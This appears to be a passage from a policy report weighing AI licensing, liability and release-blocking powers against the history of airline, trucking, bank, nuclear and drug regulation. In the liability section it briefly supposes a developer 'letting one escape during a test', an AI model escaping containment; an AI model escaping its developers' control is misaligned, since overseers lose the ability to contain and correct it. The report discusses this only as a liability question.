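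Wheeler would instead have a new federal agency enforce standards for the effects of all AI products, including small ones. His model is the FCC's treatment of Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that had to meet limits on radio interference but could otherwise work however its maker liked. Such standards are easier to enforce for radio signals, which engineers can measure, than for an AI model's effects. If a company needed a certificate before selling its product, the scheme would be a form of licence.

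### Liability

In a lawsuit, a court decides who was responsible for something that has already happened, so the law can adapt to harms that no official predicted. Companies also don't have to wait for permission, and much of the law already exists.

Ball thinks holding developers liable works badly when the harm comes from a customer's misuse. Victims receive about half of what defendants pay in American injury cases, and much of the rest goes to lawyers and administration. Juries award very different sums for similar injuries, and lawyers have a reason to sue the richest company involved even if another was more to blame. Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone, whose suppliers do not normally pay for crimes customers commit using them. The comparison is less convincing for a developer that knows its model can help with a specific catastrophic crime and could add a safeguard.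 Ball would keep developers liable for what they do with their own models, such as letting one escape during a test.

Liability works best against varied harms that are small enough for a company to pay for, which are the harms licensing handles worst. Liability works least well against a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer.

### The reply that none of these stops a release

Supporters of licensing can accept much of this criticism and still object that the alternatives would not keep a dangerous model off the market. A company that failed a private audit would lose some legal protection, and a company facing lawsuits would have to weigh them against its profits. Rules for companies would prevent a release only if they let regulators forbid it. Anthropic chose to withhold Mythos, but a less cautious developer with the same model could have released it under any of these arrangements.

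A power to block releases, like the one Amodei has proposed, would suit a regulator that could recognise a few severe dangers but couldn't certify that a model was safe in every respect. The regulator would still need good tests, because an official who wanted to stop a release would have to show that the danger was real, perhaps within days and against a company with far more engineers.

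## Do licensing agencies come to serve incumbents? The record in airlines, trucking and banking

From the 1930s until about 1980, an American company needed federal permission to fly passengers or haul most kinds of freight by truck between states. Economists who warn of capture often cite these two regimes, in which officials kept newcomers out and customers paid more as a result. The record supports much of this criticism, though it is less clear that the companies controlled the regulators.

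### Who could fly

Congress began to regulate airline routes and fares in 1938. Many airlines had failed in the Depression, yet new ones kept trying to enter the business. According to *Revisionism Revised?* (Levine, 1981), legislators feared that entrants would take revenue from the pioneers until nobody could afford to extend the network. Senator McCarran, who managed the bill, denied that it would limit the industry to existing airlines. He said officials could admit another airline between Chicago and Salt Lake City if there was enough traffic, but would refuse if there wasn't, because both airlines would fail and leave passengers without service.

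The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) applied this reasoning for most of the next forty years. It admitted a third airline to the Chicago–Miami route because it had decided that the route could "support three carriers", a decision that reached the Second Circuit in *E. Air Lines, Inc. v. Civil Aeronautics Bd* (1959). When North American Airlines wanted to sell cheap coach seats, an examiner recommended refusal because the existing airlines were already offering more coach seats and the traffic forecasts did not justify another carrier, according to the D.C. Circuit's *North Am. Airlines, Inc. v. Civil Aeronautics Bd* (1956). An incumbent could therefore weaken a newcomer's case by adding flights.

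By 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board had not admitted a single new trunk line (a major long-distance airline). Six of the original 16 had disappeared, and the other ten had 90 percent of the market, according to FindLaw. At one stage the Board would not even process applications from new companies, so a count of refusals would understate the barrier. McDonnell's *What caused airline deregulation* quotes a list of the Board's other protective measures, which included trying to arrange agreements among airlines to cut service on competitive routes and writing rules on how much meat they could put in a sandwich.

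### What passengers paid for

The Board controlled only flights between states, so flights within California and Texas showed what airlines would charge without it. William Jordan of UCLA compared California's routes with interstate routes in the Northeast. Reason's *Trends* (1973) reports his conclusion that interstate fares in 1965 would have been 32 to 47 percent lower without the Board, which means passengers paid 47 to 89 percent more than they would have otherwise. *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency* (Jordan 1975) later put the excess at as much as 50 to 100 percent.

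Because a few routes in California might not have been typical, Theodore Keeler, an economist at Berkeley, built a model of airline costs and used it to predict unregulated fares on 30 major interstate routes. He checked the model against fares on California's unregulated routes. The GAO, Congress's audit office, found his assumptions and methods "generally valid" in 1977 and used them, with some changes, for its own estimates.

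The airlines did not keep all of the difference in fares as profit. They could not compete on price, so they competed by adding flights, which left their planes emptier. The average plane was 63 percent full in the 1950s but 48 percent full in the early 1970s, according to Brookings Papers on Economic Activity's *Summary of the Papers* (1989). If a flight with 100 seats costs $6,300 to operate, the cost per passenger is $100 with 63 passengers and $131 with 48.

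McDonnell adds that by this time the regulated airlines were earning a lower rate of return than manufacturers, while unregulated airlines that flew only within one state charged less and earned more. Limiting entry can therefore cost customers a lot even when the protected companies keep little of the extra money.

### What a trucking licence was worth

Truckers could buy and sell their licences, so licence prices give a more direct measure of what a limit on entry is worth to the companies it protects.

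In 1935, Congress put interstate trucking under the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which already regulated the railways. *An Elephants’ Graveyard* (Langlois, 2021) attributes the law to the railways, which were losing their most valuable freight to trucks. Truckers already in business could apply to keep their routes, but they had to document their past service in detail. The ICC granted fewer than a third of some 89,000 applications, according to the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank.

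New trucking companies had to show that the public needed them. From 1940 to 1980, according to Econlib, they had almost no chance of getting authority to operate if anyone objected. Existing truckers could also inspect a rival's proposed rates and protest them, and the ICC would normally suspend the rates while it investigated. A 1948 law let truckers set rates together without breaking antitrust law.

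It was hard to tell from the ICC's approval rate that the agency discouraged newcomers. Reason's *Regulation of the Truckers, by the Truckers, for the Truckers* points out that the agency approved 80 percent of applications for new or extended authority, although most existing rights covered routes that truckers had served before 1935. Truckers who expected opposition had little reason to apply, or could limit their applications to routes that no rival wanted. An AI regulator that approved nearly every application could be discouraging newcomers in the same way.

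An operating right let its holder carry particular goods on particular routes. Anyone could buy a truck and hire a driver, so the price of a right reflected the extra profit the buyer expected from restricted entry. According to the Cato Institute, the truckers' own association said in 1974 that buyers paid about 15 to 20 percent of the annual revenue a right produced. Langlois values a typical licence in the mid-1970s at around $500,000 in 1982 dollars.

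Even so, the price of a route right may greatly understate what customers lost. Suppose a route brings in $1 million a year and the right to serve it sells for $200,000. A buyer who wants a 10 percent return and expects the right to last must be counting on about $20,000 a year in extra profit, or 2 percent of revenue. Langlois puts the whole gain from restricted entry at around 15 percent of revenue. Some of the gap may reflect buyers' fear that the rights would end, but much of it probably went to the drivers. Members of the Teamsters union earned a premium of more than 30 percent, according to Brookings Papers on Economic Activity.

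In *The Value of Operating Rights in Regulated Trucking*, Kamerschen and Paul (1978) disputed Milton Kafoglis's 1978 argument that the price of these rights proved a monopoly. A company might, for example, pay a high price to join two routes so that its trucks would not return empty.

Better evidence comes from what happened after Congress opened up trucking in 1980. The market value of an ICC licence fell to nothing, and the number of authorised carriers rose from 17,000 to more than 40,000 in ten years. If licences had been valuable mainly because they brought loyal customers or efficient routes, they should have kept some of their value. The losses were large enough that Leech's *Motor Carrier Act of 1980* considers how the government might compensate truckers.

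### How the industries lost

Federal regulation of airlines and trucking ended while both industries still wanted it, which would be surprising if regulators simply served the companies they regulated. The airlines fought deregulation hard, but Congress passed it in 1978, ending federal control of entry and fares by 1983 and closing the CAB in 1985. The truckers and the Teamsters lobbied just as hard against the Motor Carrier Act, which President Carter signed in July 1980.

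In *The Politics of Deregulation* (1985), Derthick and Quirk ask how a thinly spread public interest could beat organised companies and unions, and why the regulators themselves led deregulation. They give much of the credit to economists and to the politicians who took up the economists' ideas. McDonnell quotes them as writing that by the end of the 1970s "capture was nowhere in sight".

Economists had been publishing evidence against the CAB since the 1960s, but it had little effect until inflation made politicians look for ways to cut prices. The Hoover Institution also credits a growing consumer movement, dissent among the regulators, a split among the regime's defenders, and Senator Edward Kennedy's hiring of Stephen Breyer, who pushed for reform. Kennedy held hearings in 1975. That October, according to a White House paper in the Ford Presidential Library (1975), President Ford's staff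 had a bill that would gradually allow more competition on routes and fares.

Many in Congress were doubtful about deregulation because the existing service worked well enough. Passengers could see the frequent flights that regulation gave them, but nobody could identify the people who would have flown at lower fares. Levine thinks the experience of California and Texas was probably indispensable in persuading the sceptics. Members appointed by Ford and Carter then began to loosen the Board's rules before Congress changed the law, and the Board eventually campaigned for its own abolition.

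Trucking reform took longer. Presidents since Eisenhower had favoured it, and Flexner (1983), in *The effects of deregulation in the motor carrier industry*, counts 18 years of public debate before it passed. The truckers' allies in Congress could block a bill, but they could not stop Ford and Carter from filling the ICC with reformers. In late 1978 the commission started to relax its own rules. According to the Cato Institute, it let companies that carried their own goods apply to carry other people's. To restore the old rules, the truckers' allies now had to pass a law rather than block one, and Carter threatened to veto any bill that reformed too little.

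The 1980 Act also shifted part of the burden of proof to objectors. Until then, an applicant had to show that the public needed its service. Under the new law, according to Kansas State University's *Major Provisions of the Motor Carrier Act*, an applicant still had to show that it was fit and that there was some demand, but objectors had to show that the service would be against the public interest.

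Peltzman (1989), in *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation*, tried to reconcile these events with Stigler's theory. He argued that a regulatory regime loses support when its beneficiaries no longer profit from it. Regulation had once given the airlines and their employees gains worth about 10 percent of revenue, but by 1978 the cost of extra flights had used up the companies' share. He conceded that trucking did not fit, since the drivers' wage premium was still growing when Congress deregulated the industry.

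Levine and another economist, Roger Noll, disputed even the airline case when Peltzman presented his paper, and said that the gains from regulation had been rising. The airlines' fierce opposition to deregulation also suggests that they thought they still benefited from regulation.

Both regimes eventually ended, but airline regulation lasted 40 years and trucking regulation 45. A company that the CAB turned away in 1950 would have had to wait nearly three decades for another chance.

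### Why new banks disappeared

Bank charters are a closer parallel to an AI licence because officials are supposed to consider whether the bank will be safe. More than 2,000 new banks opened in the United States between 1990 and 2008, but only seven opened from 2009 to 2013, according to Banker & Tradesman. Many people blamed the drop on the rules that followed the financial crisis.

Adams and Gramlich (2016), in *Where Are All the New Banks?*, tested this explanation with a model of how investors decide whether to open a bank, using data from 1976 to 2013. They concluded that at least 75 percent of the fall in new banks would have happened without any change in regulation, because a weak economy and low interest rates had made banking less profitable. Banks profit from the gap between the interest they charge borrowers and the interest they pay depositors. The Richmond Fed explains that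 when the Federal Reserve held its main rate near zero, lending rates fell and the gap stayed narrow.

According to Adams and Gramlich, the number of new banks fell from over 130 a year to less than one. If the economy explains at least 75 percent of that fall, at most about 33 new banks a year would have opened under the old rules in the same conditions. The new rules may have deterred some or all of those 33, but it would be a mistake to assume that they did. Adams and Gramlich found regulation's separate effect harder to quantify. When hardly anyone wants to open a bank, it is difficult to tell how many investors the rules would put off in a good year.

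Both economists worked for the Federal Reserve Board, which regulates banks. The American Bankers Association's chief economist replied in InsideSources that low interest rates were "not the only reason", which is consistent with the two economists' estimate.

Simply comparing the years before and after the new rules would have made regulation seem responsible for the whole fall. If fewer AI companies start up after Congress passes a licensing law, changes in chip prices, interest rates or investors' enthusiasm might also be part of the cause, but critics will be tempted to make the same before-and-after comparison.

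### Would these cases count as capture?

Carpenter and Moss argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that people diagnose capture far too easily. They say anyone who alleges it should first explain what the public interest was, in terms that critics could disprove. The accuser should then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry's deliberate efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

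In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission would satisfy the public's demand for supervision and would come to see things the railways' way as it got older. Scholars have long quoted his letter as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only that one man with a stake in the outcome expected capture. A leaked email from an AI executive who hoped to control a regulator would have the same weakness as evidence.

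The table applies their standard to the three industries.

| What a critic must show | Airlines | Trucking | New banks after 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public interest was | Cheap and reliable flights | Cheap freight and full trucks | Disputed: safer banks or more of them |
| That policy moved towards the industry's interest | Strong evidence: no new trunk lines and high fares | Strong evidence: valuable licences and collusive rates | Little evidence |
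| That the industry meant this and helped cause it | Some evidence: airlines sought the 1938 law, but Congress had its own reasons | Stronger evidence: truckers' objections kept rivals out | Little evidence |

Carpenter and Moss think the CAB comes closest to meeting their standard, but that even in this case proof of the industry's role "remains elusive". Levine's history shows why, since he accepts that the airlines argued for regulation in 1938 but thinks Congress was trying to serve the public and made a mistake.

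Trucking arguably comes closer. Individual truckers filed the objections that kept their rivals out, so there is little doubt about their aim or their success. Langlois cites an estimate that deregulating trucks and railways together was worth at least $20 billion a year to shippers and consumers, in 1988 dollars. That suggests the old rules harmed the public on net, which would make this strong capture. But the truckers were taking advantage of a system they hadn't designed, since the railways had pushed for it and Congress had given truckers the right to object.

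Some scholars think the standard is too strict. New Rambler Review calls it "exceptionally demanding", and the law professor Sidney Shapiro told a panel covered by The Regulatory Review that an agency frequently adopting rules that favour industry raises "at least an inference of capture". The strict standard makes sense for a historian accusing an industry of capture, but someone designing a new agency should worry about weaker evidence too, because passengers paid the same high fares whether the CAB was captured or merely mistaken.

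### What carries over to AI

An AI licence would also control entry to an industry with few firms. The CAB oversaw ten trunk lines at the end, and frontier AI has fewer companies. But a new law could easily leave out the most harmful features of the old regimes. Congress could forbid the regulator to consider whether the market needs another developer, and could let competitors object to an application only by submitting evidence of danger.

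Economists could measure the Civil Aeronautics Board's effect on fares because it didn't regulate flights within a single state, which they could compare with the interstate flights it did regulate. That evidence led to the board's abolition. Similar evidence would be harder to get for a federal AI licence, which would probably cover every American developer, so the only comparison would be with countries that differ in many other ways.

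The CAB and the ICC also controlled prices, so a licensed airline could not win customers by cutting its fares. A frontier AI licence would leave companies free to undercut one another. If several companies held licences, customers would lose less from a limit on entry than airline passengers did, but they could lose as much or more if only one or two did.

The old licences also depended on market need rather than safety. Levine argued only against rules on prices and entry, and when Congress abolished the CAB, it kept the separate system for certifying that aircraft are safe.

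A safety purpose could also make favouritism harder to detect. In airlines, anyone could compare the price of a flight within California with that of a similar flight across a state border. If an AI regulator refused a newcomer's model as too dangerous, nobody would find out what the model would have done, so a refusal that protected the leading companies would be hard to distinguish from one that prevented a disaster.

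## Do approval regimes slow technology, and are they corrected? The record in nuclear power and medicines

Reactors and medicines need a licence because they can be dangerous, so they are a closer parallel to frontier AI than airline routes were. Critics complained for decades that the regulators of both were too slow, and the government eventually made them move faster. This history gives some evidence of how much delay the regulators caused and whether faster approval hurt anyone.

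### From application to operation

TerraPower, which Bill Gates co-founded, applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in March 2024 for a permit to build a reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming. It had already spent years discussing the design with the NRC's staff, and its application ran to 14,000 pages, according to Mondaq's *TerraPower Successfully Navigates The NRC Permitting Process* (2026). The staff accepted the application for review in May 2024 and finished their technical work in less than 18 months, nine months faster than they had forecast. Power Magazine's *A Historic First* (2026) reports that the commissioners authorised the permit on 4 March 2026, two years after TerraPower applied.

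The permit lets TerraPower build the plant but not operate it, and the commissioners stressed that it "does not constitute approval of the design". To get a 40-year operating licence, the company must give the NRC a safety analysis of the plant as built, and the NRC must find that the plant can run safely. TerraPower expects to finish construction by February 2031, so waiting for the permit will have taken about two of the seven years between the application and the finished plant.

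This two-step route is the older one. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) contrasts it with a one-step route, in which a single licence covers construction and operation. A company that takes two steps can start building before it has settled every detail, but the NRC may later demand changes to a plant that has already cost billions, or may hesitate to demand them. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, objected that TerraPower's reactor has no conventional containment building and that adding one after construction had begun would be impractical.

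The one-step route has not been quick either. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied in 2008 to add two reactors, got their licence in 2012 and opened the first of them in 2023. The review took four years and construction took eleven, during which the main contractor went bankrupt and the cost more than doubled.

### What NuScale's certificate cost

The NRC can also certify a reactor design before anyone has chosen a site for it. NuScale Power began talking to the NRC in 2008 about a small reactor that circulates its cooling water without pumps, and applied for certification in December 2016. The NRC's staff finished their safety report in August 2020, but the NRC did not issue the certificate until January 2023, more than two years later.

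According to World Nuclear News' *NuScale SMR receives US design certification approval*, NuScale said it had spent more than $500 million and 2 million hours of labour on the information for its application. The application had more than 12,000 pages, and the company gave the NRC over 2 million further pages to inspect. The U.S. Department of Energy's *NRC Approves NuScale Power's Uprated Small Modular Reactor Design* puts federal support for NuScale's design and licensing work at more than $575 million.

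The NRC charges applicants by the hour. By the time NuScale applied, it had paid a little over $11 million for 43,000 hours of staff time, or about $256 an hour, according to *History Made as NuScale Files First SMR Application With U.S. Nuke Regulators*, an article on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights. The first phase of the formal review took another 115,000 hours, according to NuScale's announcement on Business Wire. At the same rate, that phase would have cost about $29 million.

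NuScale therefore spent far more on producing the evidence than on the NRC's review of it. But some of the $500 million paid for engineering that any company would need before building a reactor, so the figure overstates the cost of regulation.

Both sides contributed to the delay. The NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022) points out that the staff met their 42-month schedule, although NuScale had applied before it had finished designing the pipes or testing a valve in the emergency cooling system. NuScale kept changing the design during the review. It also asked for 60 days to answer each question, twice what the NRC had proposed, and missed that target about 30 percent of the time.

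The NRC never gave NuScale an estimate of what the review would cost. Its reviewers sometimes spent a lot of effort on details without knowing how much those details affected the plant's overall safety. NuScale complained that each applicant faced heavier demands than the last, and asked for a formal way to appeal the staff's interpretations. The NRC refused because applicants could already take disputes to senior managers or the commissioners.

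The review also dealt with real dangers, and a faster review that missed them would have been worse. One design change addressed the risk that emergency cooling would move boron, which absorbs neutrons, away from where it was needed and let the chain reaction restart.

The certificate has not yet led to an American NuScale plant. A group of utilities in Utah and nearby states cancelled the first project in November 2023, after the expected price of its electricity rose by more than half. By then, NuScale wanted to sell a larger version of the reactor, which needed separate approval. The NRC granted it in May 2025, according to its *NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval Documents*. An AI regulator that took years to review each model would constantly be approving models that developers had already replaced.

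### Why reactors became so expensive

Critics of the NRC often point out that American reactors became much more expensive as the rules became stricter. But other things changed too, including wages, interest rates and the skill of construction firms.

Philip Eash-Gates, Jessika Trancik and colleagues (2020) tried to separate these causes by breaking down the cost of American plants into components. For each, they asked how much of the increase came from using more material, paying higher prices or getting less work done per hour. More than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, rather than reactor hardware. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. Labour productivity at recent plants was as little as a thirteenth of what the industry had expected.

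This method is better at showing where the extra money was spent than why. A company might hire more supervisors because its managers were disorganised or because the NRC required better records, and the expense would appear as a soft cost either way. The study is therefore strong evidence that regulation wasn't the only cause, but it doesn't set an upper limit on regulation's share.

Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016) instead compared countries, using construction costs for 349 reactors in seven of them, more than half of all reactors ever built. Costs rose much more slowly in several countries than in the United States, and fell in South Korea. All these countries regulated reactors, so requiring a licence doesn't by itself make costs rise steeply. Costs also nearly tripled among American reactors begun between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the 1979 accident at Three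 Mile Island, so the rules that followed the accident can't have caused that increase.

Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Arnulf Grubler accused Lovering and Nordhaus of selecting favourable data and including early demonstration reactors that made the trends misleading. They also objected to the use of "overnight" costs, which leave out interest. Lovering and Nordhaus both worked for the Breakthrough Institute, which advocates nuclear power.

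The objection about interest is especially important in studies of delay. Suppose a company has borrowed $5 billion at 8 percent for a nearly finished plant, then waits a year for permission to run it. The wait costs $400 million in interest, none of which appears in the overnight cost. A comparison of overnight costs could therefore miss much of the harm that a slow regulator does.

Together, the studies suggest that regulation caused some of the increase, but not all of it. They are also a weak guide to the cost of delay in AI. A reactor takes years to build after getting a permit, so the review may be a small part of the total time, but an AI model is ready to sell when a release review begins, so the review would account for nearly all of the wait.

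### The push for faster reactor permits

Congress tried to change how the NRC worked, and the White House then went much further. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 led the NRC to cut its hourly fee for developers of advanced reactors by more than half. It also required the agency to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. The same order required a "wholesale revision" of the agency's regulations (K&L Gates, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026).

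In his order, Trump blamed the NRC for the fact that only two reactors approved since 1978 had entered service. This is partly fair, but the NRC also had few applications to approve because electricity companies had lost interest in new reactors. They cancelled dozens of reactor orders in the 1970s and 1980s as growth in demand slowed and borrowing became expensive.

New rules known as Part 53 took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* (2026). Earlier rules assumed a reactor cooled by ordinary water, so other designs needed many exemptions. Part 53 lets companies base a design's safety measures on an analysis of its risks. NRC officials expect reviews to take 18 months or less and think application costs could fall by half, according to Nuclear Engineering International (2026). Congress ordered these rules in 2019,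 seven years before they took effect.

The NRC sped up before the new rules were in place. It issued three construction permits for advanced reactors in 2026, all under the old two-step system. The first went to TerraPower. The second was for the Tennessee Valley Authority's small reactor at Clinch River, as World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026) reported on 30 September. The NRC (2026) says the Clinch River review took 14 months. The third was for Long Mott, a four-reactor plant at a Dow chemical site in Texas.

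These reviews were much shorter than NuScale's, but they covered permission to build, not a finished design. They still suggest that the old rules left a lot of room for faster work. The NRC credited TerraPower's frequent discussions with its staff. In *Reactor Permits Pile Up Under Trump*, August (2026) reports that the NRC said a core team of experts had helped it finish the Long Mott review early, and quotes Dow as saying it has not yet decided to build the plant.

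The staff may also have worked faster because they were afraid not to. Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025. The following month, E&E News reported that an official from Trump's cost-cutting team had told the NRC's leaders to expect to "rubber stamp" reactors that the Energy or Defense Department had already tested. The NRC has since proposed a rule that would let applicants rely on those departments' earlier authorisations and tests. This could avoid pointless repetition, but the Energy Department also promotes nuclear power, so relying on its judgement would make the NRC's check less independent.

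It will take years to find out whether the faster reviews missed anything, since none of the three plants is running. In January, Democrats take over the committees that oversee the NRC, and they could investigate sooner.

### How the drug law changed in 1962

Before 1962, an American company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected or extended the review. The FDA's power was close to the power to block that Amodei proposes for AI. It was enough to keep out thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe deformities in more than 10,000 babies worldwide. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, repeatedly found the company's evidence inadequate, which restarted the 60 days each time. A less persistent reviewer might have let the deadline pass, and the company could then have sold the drug.

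Congress responded with a law that made companies wait for FDA approval. Companies also had to prove that a drug worked, which normally meant two well-controlled trials, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers, 2024).

Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the new law had been a costly mistake. Companies had introduced about 42 new drugs a year between 1951 and 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used the size of the market to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without the law. His prediction was close to the earlier rate, so he attributed the whole fall to the law. He also found little sign that the drugs the law kept out were worse than those it let in, and estimated that the law hurt patients about as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on medicines would have.

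His prediction was based on scientists being able to find new drugs as easily as before. But introductions of new drugs had already started to fall before the law passed, and they fell in other countries too. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas (1978) found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. If the British fall shows what would have happened anyway, regulation roughly doubled the cost of finding a drug in America. But Britain was tightening its own rules at the time, so the comparison may understate the effect.

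Other critics objected that Peltzman counted every new drug equally, although a cure matters more than a slightly altered version of an existing pill. His estimate of the harm from bad drugs was also weak, because nobody knows how many disasters like thalidomide the law prevented.

### The AIDS protests and faster access

The people harmed by a slow drug approval are usually hard to identify, but in the 1980s people with AIDS knew that they might die before the FDA approved a treatment. On 11 October 1988, more than 1,000 people protested at the FDA's headquarters in Maryland, and police arrested about 180. ACT UP, which organised the protest, wanted patients to have access to experimental drugs and wanted the FDA to decide faster.

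Ten days later, the FDA issued rules for drugs against life-threatening diseases. Officials would advise companies early in development, accept greater risks because patients did, and let companies run some of the confirming studies after approval. The FDA had been working on the rules since before the protest, at the request of Vice President George Bush. But activists had been pressing for changes for over a year, so the protest was only part of their influence.

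In 1992, the FDA went further and began to approve some drugs based on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement reasonably likely to predict whether patients will benefit. For HIV, it could use a count of immune cells instead of waiting to see who survived. The company then had to confirm the benefit in later studies. Some activists came to think this was too lenient. In 1994, the Treatment Action Group, which had split from ACT UP, asked the FDA not to approve a new HIV drug, saquinavir, without a larger trial.

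AI companies' customers might also campaign for faster approval, but few would have as strong a case as the protesters, who were willing to risk their own lives. Early access to a frontier model may put other people's lives at risk.

### User fees and the deadline

The FDA was also slow because it was short of money. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies paid for more reviewers, and the FDA promised to decide on 90 percent of applications within set deadlines. The deadline was six months for priority drugs, which were expected to improve on existing treatments, and 12 months for others. Congress cut the longer deadline to ten months in 1997. The medians below come from Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues, who studied all 1,355 new drugs that the FDA approved from 1980 to 2022.

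| Period of approval | All new drugs (months) | Priority drugs | Standard drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 to October 1992 | 26.6 | 21.6 | 33.5 |
| 1992–1997 | 18.5 | 12.1 | 22.9 |
| 1997–2002 | 12.2 | 6.4 | 16.2 |
| 2002–2007 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 17.8 |
| 2007–2012 | 10.0 | 7.1 | 13.0 |
| 2012–2017 | 10.6 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| 2017–2022 | 8.1 | 8.0 | 12.0 |

The overall median fell partly because more drugs qualified for a faster route, but standard reviews also became almost three times as fast. Since 2012, the FDA has counted its deadline for new drugs from 60 days after the company applies. This gives it eight months from the application for priority drugs and 12 for others, and the median times since then have matched those limits exactly. The deadline therefore seems to have strongly influenced when the FDA decides.

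These figures cover only the FDA's review, not the years of trials before it, and they leave out applications that failed. The record is still good evidence that money and deadlines can make a slow regulator much faster without taking away its power to refuse approval.

### Did the deadlines make drugs less safe?

In a 2008 study with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, Daniel Carpenter, who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, examined whether drugs approved just before a deadline caused more trouble later, as they might if reviewers were rushing. Of 313 drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2004, 97 were approved in the last two months before the deadline. About 14 percent of those 97 later left the market for safety reasons or got a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, compared with 3 percent of the other 216, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under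 Deadlines Set by Congress*.

The FDA replied that its own records of approval times differed from the study's and that it couldn't reproduce the result. Janet Woodcock, who ran its drug evaluation, said, "FDA won't approve a drug if we're not ready". A colleague added that the FDA approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. If that were true, the study would have put many drugs in the wrong group.

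Carpenter rechecked his data and admitted that he and his co-authors had missed four or five warnings, but said that the FDA had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives his corrected figures, with troubled drugs making up 15 percent of 88 drugs in the first group (about 13) and 5 percent of 226 in the second (about 11). The gap was smaller than before but still large, although with so few troubled drugs, moving a few between the groups could change it substantially.

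*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), a later study with more data, found that once the six-month deadline existed, the FDA was about eight times as likely to approve a waiting priority drug in the sixth month as in the fourth. There was no such rush before the deadline existed. Drugs approved just before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons, compared with other drugs.

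Difficult drugs might take longer to review and cause more problems, which would produce this pattern without any rushing. Carpenter and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing drugs for the same disease and taking account of how new each one was. Their comparison group also included drugs that missed the deadline, which should have been at least as difficult. These precautions help, but Carpenter said in 2008 that nobody could show that two more months would have made the difference for any particular drug.

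The deadlines may have done more good than harm. *Special FDA designations for drug development* reports that the FDA was twice as likely to revise a priority drug's label after approval as a standard drug's. But priority drugs gave the typical patient the equivalent of about nine extra weeks of good health, compared with less than three days for standard drugs. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster access under the 1992 law was worth well over 100,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons led to the loss of at most about 56,000. They obtained the first figure by converting economic gains into years of life, so it is less reliable than a count of patients.

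The risk of setting a deadline for AI approvals depends on what happens when officials miss it. The FDA can reject an application or take longer, which its managers became more willing to do in 2008. If an AI law instead let a model go on sale whenever the regulator ran out of time, as drugs could before 1962, a company would have a reason to answer the regulator's questions slowly.

### Do industry fees amount to capture?

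By 2008, company fees paid for about half of the $680 million a year the FDA spent reviewing new drugs. When the law creating the fees passed, critics warned that it would make the FDA too dependent on the companies, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). The fee per application rose from $100,000 in 1993 to $2.37 million in 2016. *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review for emergency physicians, argues that this income also gives Congress less reason to fund the agency. It also reports that the share of applications that succeeded rose from 60 percent in the early 1990s to 80 percent by 2000.

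The higher success rate could mean that the FDA had lowered its standards, but companies may also have submitted better applications after getting earlier advice. A company pays the same fee whether the FDA approves or rejects its drug, so the fee gives the FDA no direct financial reason to approve it. The fees do give the FDA a reason to decide on time, because Congress could let them lapse if the agency kept missing its deadlines.

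The companies clearly influence this arrangement, since they negotiate fees and deadlines with the FDA every five years before Congress renews the law. It is much less clear that the result is against the public interest. Patients wanted faster decisions too, and the estimates of lives saved suggest that the public gained overall. At most, this looks like the weak form of capture. The better evidence for it comes from after approval, where Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues point to long delays in the studies meant to confirm the benefits of drugs approved early.

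The NRC also gets most of its money from the industry, yet for decades people accused it of being too slow and too strict. One reason may be how the companies pay. A reactor developer pays for every hour of review, so the applicant bears the cost of a slow decision. Congress sets the NRC's total budget, so the agency doesn't get more money by working slowly. But for most of its history it didn't lose any either, whereas the FDA had to meet deadlines to keep its fees.

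An AI regulator that relied on company money could therefore lean towards speed or delay, depending on what the payments rewarded. A levy on all large developers, not tied to any single application or deadline, would avoid both incentives, though the companies could still lobby Congress to reduce it.

### Who corrected the regulators, and how long it took

On 1 December 2026, Congress passed another law about slow approvals, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. It changes the environmental reviews that federal agencies must carry out before approving major projects, including reactors, and limits shorter reviews to one year and full reviews to two. A 2023 law already contained similar limits, but the new one adds consequences for agencies that miss them, such as restrictions on officials' travel. It also gives opponents 150 days to sue after an approval. *Congress Passes Landmark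 Permitting Reform Bill* (Greenberg Traurig, 2026) describes these provisions and notes that nuclear approvals are exempt from a further deadline of 90 to 120 days for acting once a review is complete.

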